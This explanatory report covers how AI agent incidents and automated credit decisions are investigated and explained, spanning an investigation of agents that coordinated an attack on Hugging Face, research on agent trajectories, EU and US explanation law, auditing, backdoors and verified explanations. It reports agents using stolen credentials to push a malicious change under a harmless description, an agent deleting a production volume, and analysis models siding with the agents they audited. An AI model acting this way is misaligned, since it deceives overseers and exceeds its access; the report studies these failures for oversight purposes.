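Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment had been reset. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this, they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This method is useful for testing any log's completeness because it starts from events that someone else recorded.

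The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and ran the searches that selected the transcripts. It said it had not redacted them, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

The investigators could not replay the agents' decisions because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They could read what the agents had written about their reasons, but they could not remove a message from an agent's input and see whether the agent would still have joined the attack.

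Readers of the published report can see less of the raw reasoning than the researchers could, because OpenAI allowed the report to quote only thirty passages. The report paraphrases others.

### Delegating the reading to a model

Three people could not read this material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

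One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to side with the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the agent in the transcript had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not clearly identify this as malicious and deceptive.

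GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had a conflict of interest, because it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

The main findings are better supported than the details. A large volume of data from two kinds of record, which agree with each other, supports the existence of the board, the number of messages and the broad course of the attack. Individual anecdotes and the classification of messages by purpose depend much more on the model's interpretation.

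### Explaining an agent from its whole run

Researchers are trying to make this kind of reading more reliable. An agent's *trajectory* is the full sequence of its actions and the results it received, and explaining a failure may require drawing on many of those steps.

Feature attribution is of limited use for locating faults in an agent's run. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark six kinds of fault in the logs of 50 runs by an airline customer-service agent. One was losing track of the current state, for example by relying on outdated information about a booking. This fault appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. SHAP values also ranked it among the best predictors of failure across all the runs, but only the marked logs could show where a particular run had gone wrong.

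The sample is small, and the paper's counts of 28 successes and 22 failures don't match its percentages, which imply 31 and 19. The faults also correlate with failure but may not cause it. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend that every explanation of an agent include the part of the log that supports it and the results of a check, such as a replay.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) divides the user's goal into separate requirements. For each requirement, it checks at every step whether the agent's next action treated the requirement as settled and whether the log contains evidence that it was. A model proposes the answers and must point to a place in the log for each, and ordinary software rejects answers whose pointers don't fit.

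This method could have been useful in the PocketOS case, where the agent acted as though the volume belonged to the staging environment. If nothing in the session log supported that, the step would count as "ungrounded". If the agent had already written that the volume belonged to staging, the step would count as "self grounded", which Vineis and colleagues group with the steps where behaviour matches the evidence. An auditor should be suspicious of that label, because an agent can write down a guess as a fact.

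They compared the resulting reports with ones that people had written from 32 of the logs. Their method correctly captured 82% of the items in the human-written reports, compared with 6% when the same model filled in the same form in one go. The scoring was very strict, since any error in an item made the whole item wrong.

The results of Vineis and colleagues also support METR's caution about model readers. When they asked a model simply to explain a log in prose, human raters approved of the overall quality of 22% of the explanations, while another model approved of 83%. They call an explanation faithful if it matches the log. Such an explanation may still be unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the log doesn't show what caused the model's output.

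To get at causes, researchers can ask which earlier step led to a given action. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, call this trajectory attribution and have published more than 1,300 labelled trajectories for testing methods. One of the methods they tried leaves out one step at a time. In its simplest form,

influence of step i = p(action | all earlier steps) − p(action | all earlier steps except i)

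If an agent leaks a password with probability 0.9 after reading a certain email, and with probability 0.1 when someone removes the email from its history, the email's influence is 0.8. This is the hint test applied to material already in the log. The test requires running the model, so the log alone is not enough.

The labels in this collection are less reliable than such a measurement. A language model helped write them, people reviewed them, and each trajectory is labelled with exactly one main cause. Chen and colleagues did this to keep the labels consistent, and they list other contributing steps separately for some of the unsafe actions. But some actions, like the refusal in the toy loan network, have two equally necessary causes.

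### Evidence held by several firms

Often no single company has the full record of what an agent did. For the PocketOS deletion, Cursor would have the agent's session, Anthropic would have the model's input and output text, and Railway would have the request to delete the volume. PocketOS would know who had created the access token and what it was for. Whatever the law requires each firm to record, an investigator still has to combine the information.

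Investigators can trace a request more easily if the firms attach the same identifier to it as it passes between them. Otherwise, investigators have to match records by content and time. The PocketOS incident took nine seconds, so clocks that differ by a few seconds could put its events in the wrong order. In the Hugging Face case, some agents exchanged files through outside services, and the copy of the message board that METR received did not include those exchanges.

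Separate records also help, because a company that falsifies its own log can't change anyone else's. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts match that account. Crane and Railway had reasons to blame each other for the lost database, yet both published the same command. This is strong evidence that the command was sent, even if neither company used a hash chain.

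For the refused loan applicant, the credit agency's log is the most useful outside record. It would show whether the bank sent a query at 10:02:13 and what the agency replied, but not the loan officer's note, which only the bank has.

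## Does the law ask for an explanation, a record or both?

Whether the refused applicant learns about the loan officer's note depends on what the law makes the bank hand over. Some rules give the applicant a right to an explanation. Others require companies to keep logs, or banks to manage the risks of their models under a regulator's supervision.

| Rule | What it requires | Who receives it | Applies |
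|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of an automated decision | The person concerned | Now |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person concerned | Disputable before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Regulators, on request | From 2 December 2027 for credit assessment |
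| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for refusing credit | The applicant | Now |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Management of model risk, including explainability | The financial regulator | From 1 May 2027 |

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them if a contract requires it, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

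The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much information that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated CK as not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the assessment. D&B went to court and argued that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more than it already had. In October 2019 the court ruled against it. D&B had given CK a score and stated that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but CK could not tell from this where the score came from.

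CK won, but received nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had added no information since. CK challenged the council in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to provide. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
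- the mathematical formula
- the value D&B had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which D&B treated different data as equivalent

CK could have used these to recalculate the score. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check that the information was accurate.

The score D&B disclosed suggested that CK's credit was very good, but the assessment the operator received had led it to refuse CK a contract costing €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's information was false. If it was false, "equal weighting" was an unfaithful explanation, because it described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

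### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must give this explanation even if its system is complicated, and must make clear which of their personal data it used. If D&B's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, D&B must explain the difference.

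The word "actually" makes this close to a requirement of faithfulness. Neither a general description of credit scoring nor a convincing account of a calculation that D&B did not use would meet it.

Handing over the algorithm does not count as an explanation either. The Court of Justice ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough. For a large neural network, both would be unreadable. A bank that sent an applicant its raw decision log would probably fail to explain its decision for the same reason.

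The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. To produce one for a language model, the bank has to rerun the model with one fact changed, so in practice it needs a good decision log.

A true counterfactual can leave out the deciding factor. Suppose the bank tests only changes in debt and income and finds that less debt would have led to approval. It can truthfully tell the applicant this without mentioning the officer's note, even if removing the note would also have led to approval. The duty to identify the personal data used may help, since a note about an applicant is probably personal data.

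The Vienna court had also asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it to check that the decision was really based on it. The Court did not include this condition in its answer. It pointed out that people can already check the accuracy of their personal data under the general right of access, but that covers only the inputs to the score. CK is entitled to a true explanation of the score, but not necessarily to the means to check that the explanation is true.

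### Trade secrets

D&B cannot refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might. The Court also ruled that an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret is incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or court has to weigh each case.

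Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, so they can in principle compare an explanation with the system it describes. In CK's case, however, the Court's judgment came more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, published that month by the law firm White & Case.

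### The AI Act's right to an explanation

A bank might argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover application 4471, because Officer 118 confirmed the refusal and the decision was not "solely" automated. The officer's click after 12 seconds is weak evidence that a person made the decision, but the applicant would have to win that argument before relying on Article 22.

The EU's AI Act avoids this problem because its right to an explanation still applies when a person signs off on the decision. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a *deployer*, the organisation using the system, takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. National Law Review lists credit assessment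 among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III.

The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank could explain the system's role by saying that the model recommends and an officer approves. For the main elements, it might repeat the model's stated reason, that debt was above 40% of income. Article 86 has no equivalent of the words "actually applied", so it is less clear that this reason must be the real one. Judges might well read that requirement into "meaningful", which also appears in the GDPR.

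Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. That seems right for fully automated refusals, but Article 86 could matter a great deal for decisions that a person formally approves.

### The AI Act's logs

*Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and monitor its operation.

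For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, Article 12 also sets minimum contents. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for credit assessment, so a bank could read "events" broadly and keep the full prompt, the retrieved documents and the reasoning trace, or read it narrowly and keep much less. Article 12 also does not require hash chains or any other way of making the log tamper-evident.

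*Article 19* of the Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires *providers*, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market, to keep the logs they control. *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial services law requires.

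Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. The expert in CK's case wanted scores from the six months before and after CK's own. A company that deleted every entry at six months could never produce that full list, and it would have deleted its log of CK's assessment years before the Court of Justice ruled.

None of the three articles gives the refused applicant a right to see the log. The log's main users are the companies and the authorities that supervise them. The European Commission's summary of *Article 26* does include a duty to inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions, so they at least know there may be something to ask about.

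### When the AI Act applies

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The rules on logs now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The Regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

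Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the AI Omnibus did not postpone, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But its right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

The transitional rules make an earlier start even less likely. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every credit model in use today is in that group. On a literal reading, a bank could keep using such a model unchanged after December 2027 without having to give applicants an Article 86 explanation or keep the Act's logs. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

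This loophole may not last long for language models, because companies replace them often. How long it lasts depends largely on whether a new version counts as a significant change in design, and a bank will have an incentive to argue that it does not.

National authorities will do most of the supervision. Member states should have designated them by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that in the summer of 2026 several countries had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

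The EU's AI Office supervises some systems directly, including many in which the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the Office can fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. This penalty covers only what the company tells the regulator, not what it writes in a letter to a refused applicant.

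### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B implements the Act. Its official commentary, as quoted by CDIA, a trade association for companies that handle consumer data, requires a lender to "disclose the actual reasons for denial", even if the applicant cannot see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness.

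The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how this applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders owe specific reasons even if they use black-box models that make the reasons hard to identify. Under *Circular 2023-03* (2023), ticking a reason on the checklist in the government's sample forms is enough only if that reason is specific and was one of the principal reasons for the refusal.

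The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders can no longer assume that the bureau reads the law this way, but the withdrawal did not repeal the duty that the circulars interpreted, which was already in the Act and Regulation B. A lender that gives no specific reasons because its model is too complicated still risks breaking the law.

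"Actual reasons" seems to require faithfulness, and it is stronger than the wording of Article 86. But it is ambiguous when a model combines several factors. The small loan network described earlier would have approved the refused applicant with either less debt or more income, so a lender could call either debt or income the actual reason. If the lender can give only one principal reason, the reason it gives depends on which comparison it chooses.

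A lender can therefore satisfy the wording with an attribution method that others could reasonably dispute. The applicant receives only the notice and cannot tell how the lender chose the reasons. Regulators, or experts in a lawsuit, would have to check the reasons against the model, and they would need the model as it was on the day of the refusal.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires only creditors to give reasons. As the CFPB noted in the 2023 circular, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires notices from anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers.

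### What Canadian banks and insurers owe their regulator

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), covers how financial institutions manage their models, not what they tell a particular customer. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 for banks, branches of foreign banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies.

OSFI's guideline covers all kinds of models, from traditional actuarial tools to AI. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, it sets out principles and does not ban any modelling approach, so a bank that manages the risks may use a neural network whose decisions nobody can fully explain. During the consultation, institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some for each part of a model's life cycle. OSFI's expectations also depend on the risks involved and on the institution's size and complexity.

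A principles-based guideline leaves institutions a lot of freedom in how they test their explanations, but a supervisor can ask a bank for evidence about thousands of decisions, such as how often its stated reasons still hold when the model is rerun. A refused applicant has only one letter and could not find this out.

### Are reasons that people can contest enough?

The Court of Justice says the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, takes a similar view of Article 86 in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants explanations that enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively.

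The work by Freiesleben, Meding and König discussed earlier casts doubt on whether technical explanations can do this, because the usual ones do not prove that a refusal was wrong. If a right to contest a decision depends on such proof, the explanations companies are most likely to provide are inadequate.

One reply is that a person can contest a decision without proving that the model made an error. Someone told that their debt exceeds 40% of their income can answer, without knowing anything about Shapley values, that the income figure is out of date, that they repaid part of the debt last week, or that the limit is unreasonable for a person with large savings. The Court's insistence on concise, intelligible explanations fits this view, since an explanation that satisfies a machine-learning researcher might give an ordinary applicant nothing to dispute.

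This is a good answer to the demand for technical detail, but the explanation still needs to be faithful. Suppose the officer's note caused the refusal, but the bank gives the applicant's debt as the reason. The applicant could prove that the debt figure was wrong and still be refused, because the note would still be in the prompt. Applicants can contest only the reasons they receive, so they would waste their one opportunity on a reason that played no part in the decision, however easy it was to contest.

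The right to human intervention could make up for some of this. Unlike the applicant, a reviewer at the bank can correct the income, take out the note and run the model again, but Article 22 does not specifically require the reviewer to do any of these things.

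## Can an outsider check that an explanation is true?

A refused loan applicant usually has one decision, one explanation and no way to run the model again. They can check whether the facts in the explanation are right and whether the stated reason would justify a refusal. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that these checks can never expose a lender that made up the reason.

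They compare the lender to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their white shoes. The person turned away is wearing white shoes, so the explanation is consistent with what happened. It is shown to be false only when the bouncer lets in somebody else wearing white shoes.

### A lender that refuses on age and cites income

Suppose a lender secretly refuses everyone aged 60 or over, and approves anyone younger who earns at least £20,000. Anna is 63 and earns £31,000. After refusing her, the lender looks for a respectable rule that she also fails, such as a minimum income of £35,000, and gives that as its reason instead of the real one. Anna does earn less than £35,000, and an income limit is an ordinary reason to refuse a loan, so the explanation gives her nothing to object to.

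The lender can always find a rule that uses only permitted facts and refuses Anna. Every rule based on permitted facts has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two refuses Anna, so half of these rules fit her refusal. If the lender sorts incomes into four bands, for example, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules based on income alone, and eight of them refuse people in Anna's band.

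Ben is 41, also earns £31,000 and got the loan. If he and Anna compare letters, they will see that the rule in Anna's would have refused Ben too. No rule based on income alone can treat them differently, so none of the 16 fits both decisions. If Ben had been in another income band, four rules would still have fitted both, and the lender could have claimed to use any of them.

Le Merrer and Trédan call two applicants an *incoherent pair* if they match on every permitted fact but get different decisions. A lender has such pairs only if it uses a forbidden fact, and if it does, at least one exists among all possible applicants, though perhaps not among the people who actually applied. Real applicants also differ in many ways, so if Ben had less debt than Anna, the lender could reply that its income limit depends on debt. Even if they matched on both income and debt, their different decisions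 would show only that something else mattered, not that it was age.

A tester can look for pairs more systematically by sending invented applications that differ only in the forbidden facts. To estimate how often this would work, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They treated employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden, and swapped these details between customers. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, swapping age alone in 1.40%, and swapping sex and status in 0.27%. If p is the chance that one pair exposes the lender, then

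chance of finding at least one incoherent pair in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The tester needs about 106 pairs to reach 99% when p is 4.25%, and about 1,700 when it is 0.27%. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9%.) The networks in this experiment relied only weakly on the forbidden facts. Anna's lender would be much easier to catch, because changing an applicant's age from 63 to 41 reverses the refusal whenever the applicant earns enough. But a lender can limit how many applications it accepts from one source, and outsiders may not know which facts its model uses.

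### How many letters an auditor needs

A consumer group could collect letters from many real applicants instead of submitting invented applications. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many letters the group would need. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants, along with the decision and explanation each received. An explanation consists of a *region*, the set of similar applicants it is supposed to hold for, and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions inside that region. LIME fits this description, at least implicitly, but SHAP does not, because it is unclear what region or rule a set of Shapley values represents.

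An explanation's error is the chance that its rule and the model disagree about a random applicant in the region:

local loss = probability(rule's decision ≠ model's decision, given that the applicant is in the region)

The auditor wants to know what share of explanations have a local loss above some limit γ. To judge Anna's explanation, it needs the decisions on other people in her region. If the region contains a share λ of all applicants, a sample of n letters will include about n × λ from that region. If λ is one in a thousand, the auditor has to collect about 10,000 letters to get ten useful comparisons.

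Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that no cleverer method avoids this problem. Let λ be the share of applicants in the smallest region and ε the error the auditor will tolerate. For any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations that it will misjudge at least a third of the time unless

n > c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. They also describe a method that succeeds, apart from logarithmic factors, with

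n ≈ 1/ε² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε²)

For small ε, both numbers grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the size of the regions doubles the number of letters.

Regions become tiny when a model uses many facts. Suppose Anna's explanation covers applicants who resemble her on every fact the lender records, and a third of applicants resemble her on each fact. If the facts are unrelated, her region contains a ninth of applicants with two facts, and one in 3.5 billion with 20. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a similar result for an artificial dataset of points on three nested spheres. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one point in a billion.

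In real data, the facts are usually related, so the regions may be larger. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think outsiders can audit some explanations, such as the rules produced by Anchors, when the model has few features, but they consider auditing practically impossible for images and other high-dimensional data.

The bound applies to an auditor that has to take applicants as they come. An auditor that can invent applicants needs far fewer, because it can put them all inside Anna's region. However, even a local loss of zero there would not prove that her letter was true. Suppose the lender defines her region as people aged 60 to 70 who earn between £25,000 and £35,000. The real rule refuses all of them for their age. The invented rule also refuses all of them, but for their income, so the local loss is zero. Ben's approval would expose the lie, but he is outside the region. Bhattacharjee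 and von Luxburg accept that a low loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

### When the two sides want different things

A lender may not need to lie, because it can choose which explanation to give. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial uses of explanations. Engineers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan would rather give one that the applicant can't use against it. Explanation methods give different results for the same decision, which is a nuisance for the engineers but lets the bank pick the explanation that suits it.

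Bordt and colleagues found that, with a common kind of model trained on the German Credit dataset, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations of the same decision, so a bank would have many to choose from. The bank can also influence its explanations through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the two models' predictions quite differently even where they matched. A bank could pick whichever model produced the more convenient reasons and justify the choice by the model's accuracy.

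Even an examiner with the source code and training data would struggle to dispute the bank's explanation. They could check whether the bank had implemented SHAP correctly, but there is no uniquely correct explanation to compare the bank's with. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise examiners to ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions, because "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless." An examiner who suspects age discrimination can compare approval rates for older and younger applicants, and can resubmit Anna's application with a different age. Anna would learn more about her refusal from that result than from any letter from the lender.

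This advice seems right for an examiner who already suspects something and can trust the answers. Later work casts some doubt on both conditions.

A bank that recognises an auditor's test applications can answer them more fairly than it answers real ones. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who sends 200 queries for each of two groups. The provider can hide an excess gap of one percentage point between the groups by changing only two answers. The auditor can mix in queries whose honest answers it already knows, but these help only if the provider can't tell which they are. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) likewise concludes that an auditor needs some prior idea of what honest answers would look like to detect manipulated ones.

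Explanations can also alert an examiner to a problem nobody suspected. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studies language models that classify a text and summarise their reasons. An attacker had planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that forces the model to give a particular label. Often the trigger changed the label but the text did not support the model's summary, so an auditor could suspect a problem after a single query, without knowing the trigger. When the attack also disguised the explanation, a second check recovered only part of this warning sign. The paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates". A bank that writes its own refusal letters is closer to the case where the explanation is disguised.

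A regulator could also specify the explanation method, its settings and any reference data before applications arrive, instead of leaving those choices to the bank. The bank would still choose its model, and outsiders would need a way to check that it had followed the required method.

### Proving that the bank ran the agreed method

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check for LIME. The bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, and LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment. The bank then sends each applicant a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that running LIME with those settings on the committed model produces this explanation. The applicant can verify the proof without learning the weights.

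LIME chooses its altered copies of the input at random, so a dishonest bank might keep drawing new copies until it liked the result. To prevent this, ExpProof has the bank commit to one random number in advance and the applicant send another, and the two together determine the copies. The bank then proves that the linear model LIME fits to these copies is within a small margin of the best possible fit, which takes less work than proving every step of the fitting.

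Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and LIME used 300 altered copies of each input. The table gives averages for the version of LIME they consider most practical and for BorderLIME. BorderLIME first looks for a nearby input that gets the opposite decision, then explains the model's behaviour there.

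| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

A bank could feasibly do this for every refusal, and it would prevent the trick Anna's lender used. The lender would have committed to a model that refuses people for their age, so it could not produce a valid proof for an explanation of a different model.

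But the proof doesn't show that LIME gives a faithful account of the committed model. Suppose the model refuses a 75-year-old a loan solely because of age, and LIME tests only copies of the application with ages between 73 and 77. The model refuses every copy, so LIME finds that age makes no difference. The lender can still prove that it computed this explanation correctly. BorderLIME is meant to help in such cases by looking for a point where the decision changes.

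Yadav and colleagues also point out that a bank could train its model to produce innocent-looking explanations alongside biased decisions. The commitment would then bind the bank to a model built to deceive. They regard faithfulness and resistance to such attacks as separate requirements, which ExpProof does not meet.

The cost would be much higher for a language model, because LIME needs hundreds of runs for one explanation. At the speed and price that Solberg reports for Sable, the program for proving language-model outputs, 300 runs of 4,096 tokens would take nearly eight hours and cost about $19. The proofs would cover only the model's outputs, not the rest of LIME, and would not keep the weights secret.

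### Explanations that come with a guarantee

A *formal explanation* is a set of inputs that guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. Researchers also call it a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation. For a model f and an input x, a set S of features is a sufficient reason if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that has the same values as x on S

Anna's lender could not credibly claim that her income was a sufficient reason for refusing her the loan, because a 41-year-old with the same income gets it. Her age is a sufficient reason, because the lender refuses every 63-year-old.

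A decision can have several sufficient reasons. Suppose another lender refuses anyone with a past default, and also anyone with both a low income and a high debt. If all three apply to an applicant, the past default alone is a sufficient reason for refusal, and so are the low income and high debt together. The second set is *minimal*, because dropping either fact breaks the guarantee, but it isn't *minimum*, because the past default is a smaller sufficient set. Both explanations are true, so the guarantee rules out false reasons but still lets the lender choose the explanation it prefers, which is the discretion that worries Bordt and colleagues.

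How hard it is to find such explanations depends on the kind of model. If the model compares a single weighted sum with a threshold, checking a proposed set is easy. Someone can give each of the other inputs the value that pushes the score furthest towards the opposite decision. If the decision survives that, it survives everything. This shortcut fails for a network with several layers, where the effect of one input can depend on the values of others. With 30 free yes-or-no inputs, there are about a billion combinations to rule out. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves the following results:

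| Model | Checking a proposed set | Finding a smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Single weighted sum | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Neural network with several layers | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

*Polynomial time* means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an *NP-complete* problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. For a *coNP-complete* problem, one counterexample refutes the claim, but no known method can always confirm efficiently that none exists. The Σ₂ᵖ problem here combines both difficulties, since the task is to find a set S of inputs such that no change to the other inputs alters the decision.

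Limiting how far the other inputs may vary does not make the problem easier in theory. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that finding a smallest set remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks with this limit. All these results concern the worst case, and the problem may be easier for particular networks.

### How large a network can get one

In practice, software usually looks for a minimal set rather than a smallest one, and lets the other inputs vary only slightly. It tests the features one at a time with a *verifier*, a program that proves statements about a network. The verifier checks whether the decision could change if this feature varied along with those already allowed to vary. If not, the software lets this feature vary too. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation. The testing order can affect which features end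 up in the explanation, because two features may each be irrelevant alone but change the decision together.

Verifiers often run out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives the example of a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine features. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can vary without changing the classification, and finds a counterexample for feature 6. It then times out on feature 7, proves that feature 8 can vary, and times out on feature 9. The usual procedure reports features 6, 7 and 9 as the explanation, although 7 and 9 may be irrelevant. The paper's method instead labels a feature "unknown" when the verifier times out on it, and lets that feature vary in later queries. In the example, the verifier then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, and only feature 7 remains unknown.

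The largest network with formal explanations as of 2026 appears to be one that De Palma and colleagues used, with 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 activations. It recognises handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, and each pixel could vary by up to a quarter of the brightness range. Their method averaged about 74 minutes per image over three images. The explanations contained 457 pixels, well over half the image, and the verifier had reached no conclusion about 249 of them. The network had also been specially trained to resist small input changes so that verifiers could prove its robustness.

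*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tried a different approach on a small network that recognises objects in colour photographs, where exact methods timed out or ran out of memory. It uses approximate bounds on the network's output, which take less computation and let it rule out many pixels at once. The bounds are cautious, so the guarantee still holds, but the explanation may include pixels that don't matter. After about 32 minutes per image, FAME had shown that an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels could vary very slightly without changing the network's answer, which left more than half the photograph in the explanation. The paper reports a lower average of 241 such pixels for the full procedure, which includes a final round of checks.

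*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by first explaining a smaller, simplified version of the network. Any set of features that guarantees the simplified network's decision also guarantees the original's, though the set may be larger than necessary. None of these methods is close to handling a large language model. Even the 7-billion-parameter model used to test zkLLM is about 400 times the size of the largest network that De Palma and colleagues used.

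Guarantees are more feasible for a lender. On a network with two hidden layers of ten units, not much smaller than the ones in ExpProof, the method of De Palma and colleagues took an average of 21 seconds to explain a digit. A lender could also choose a model for which guarantees take less computation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies models that pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results. The verifier can then examine one feature at a time, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The method still depends on such queries, which, according to the paper, "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

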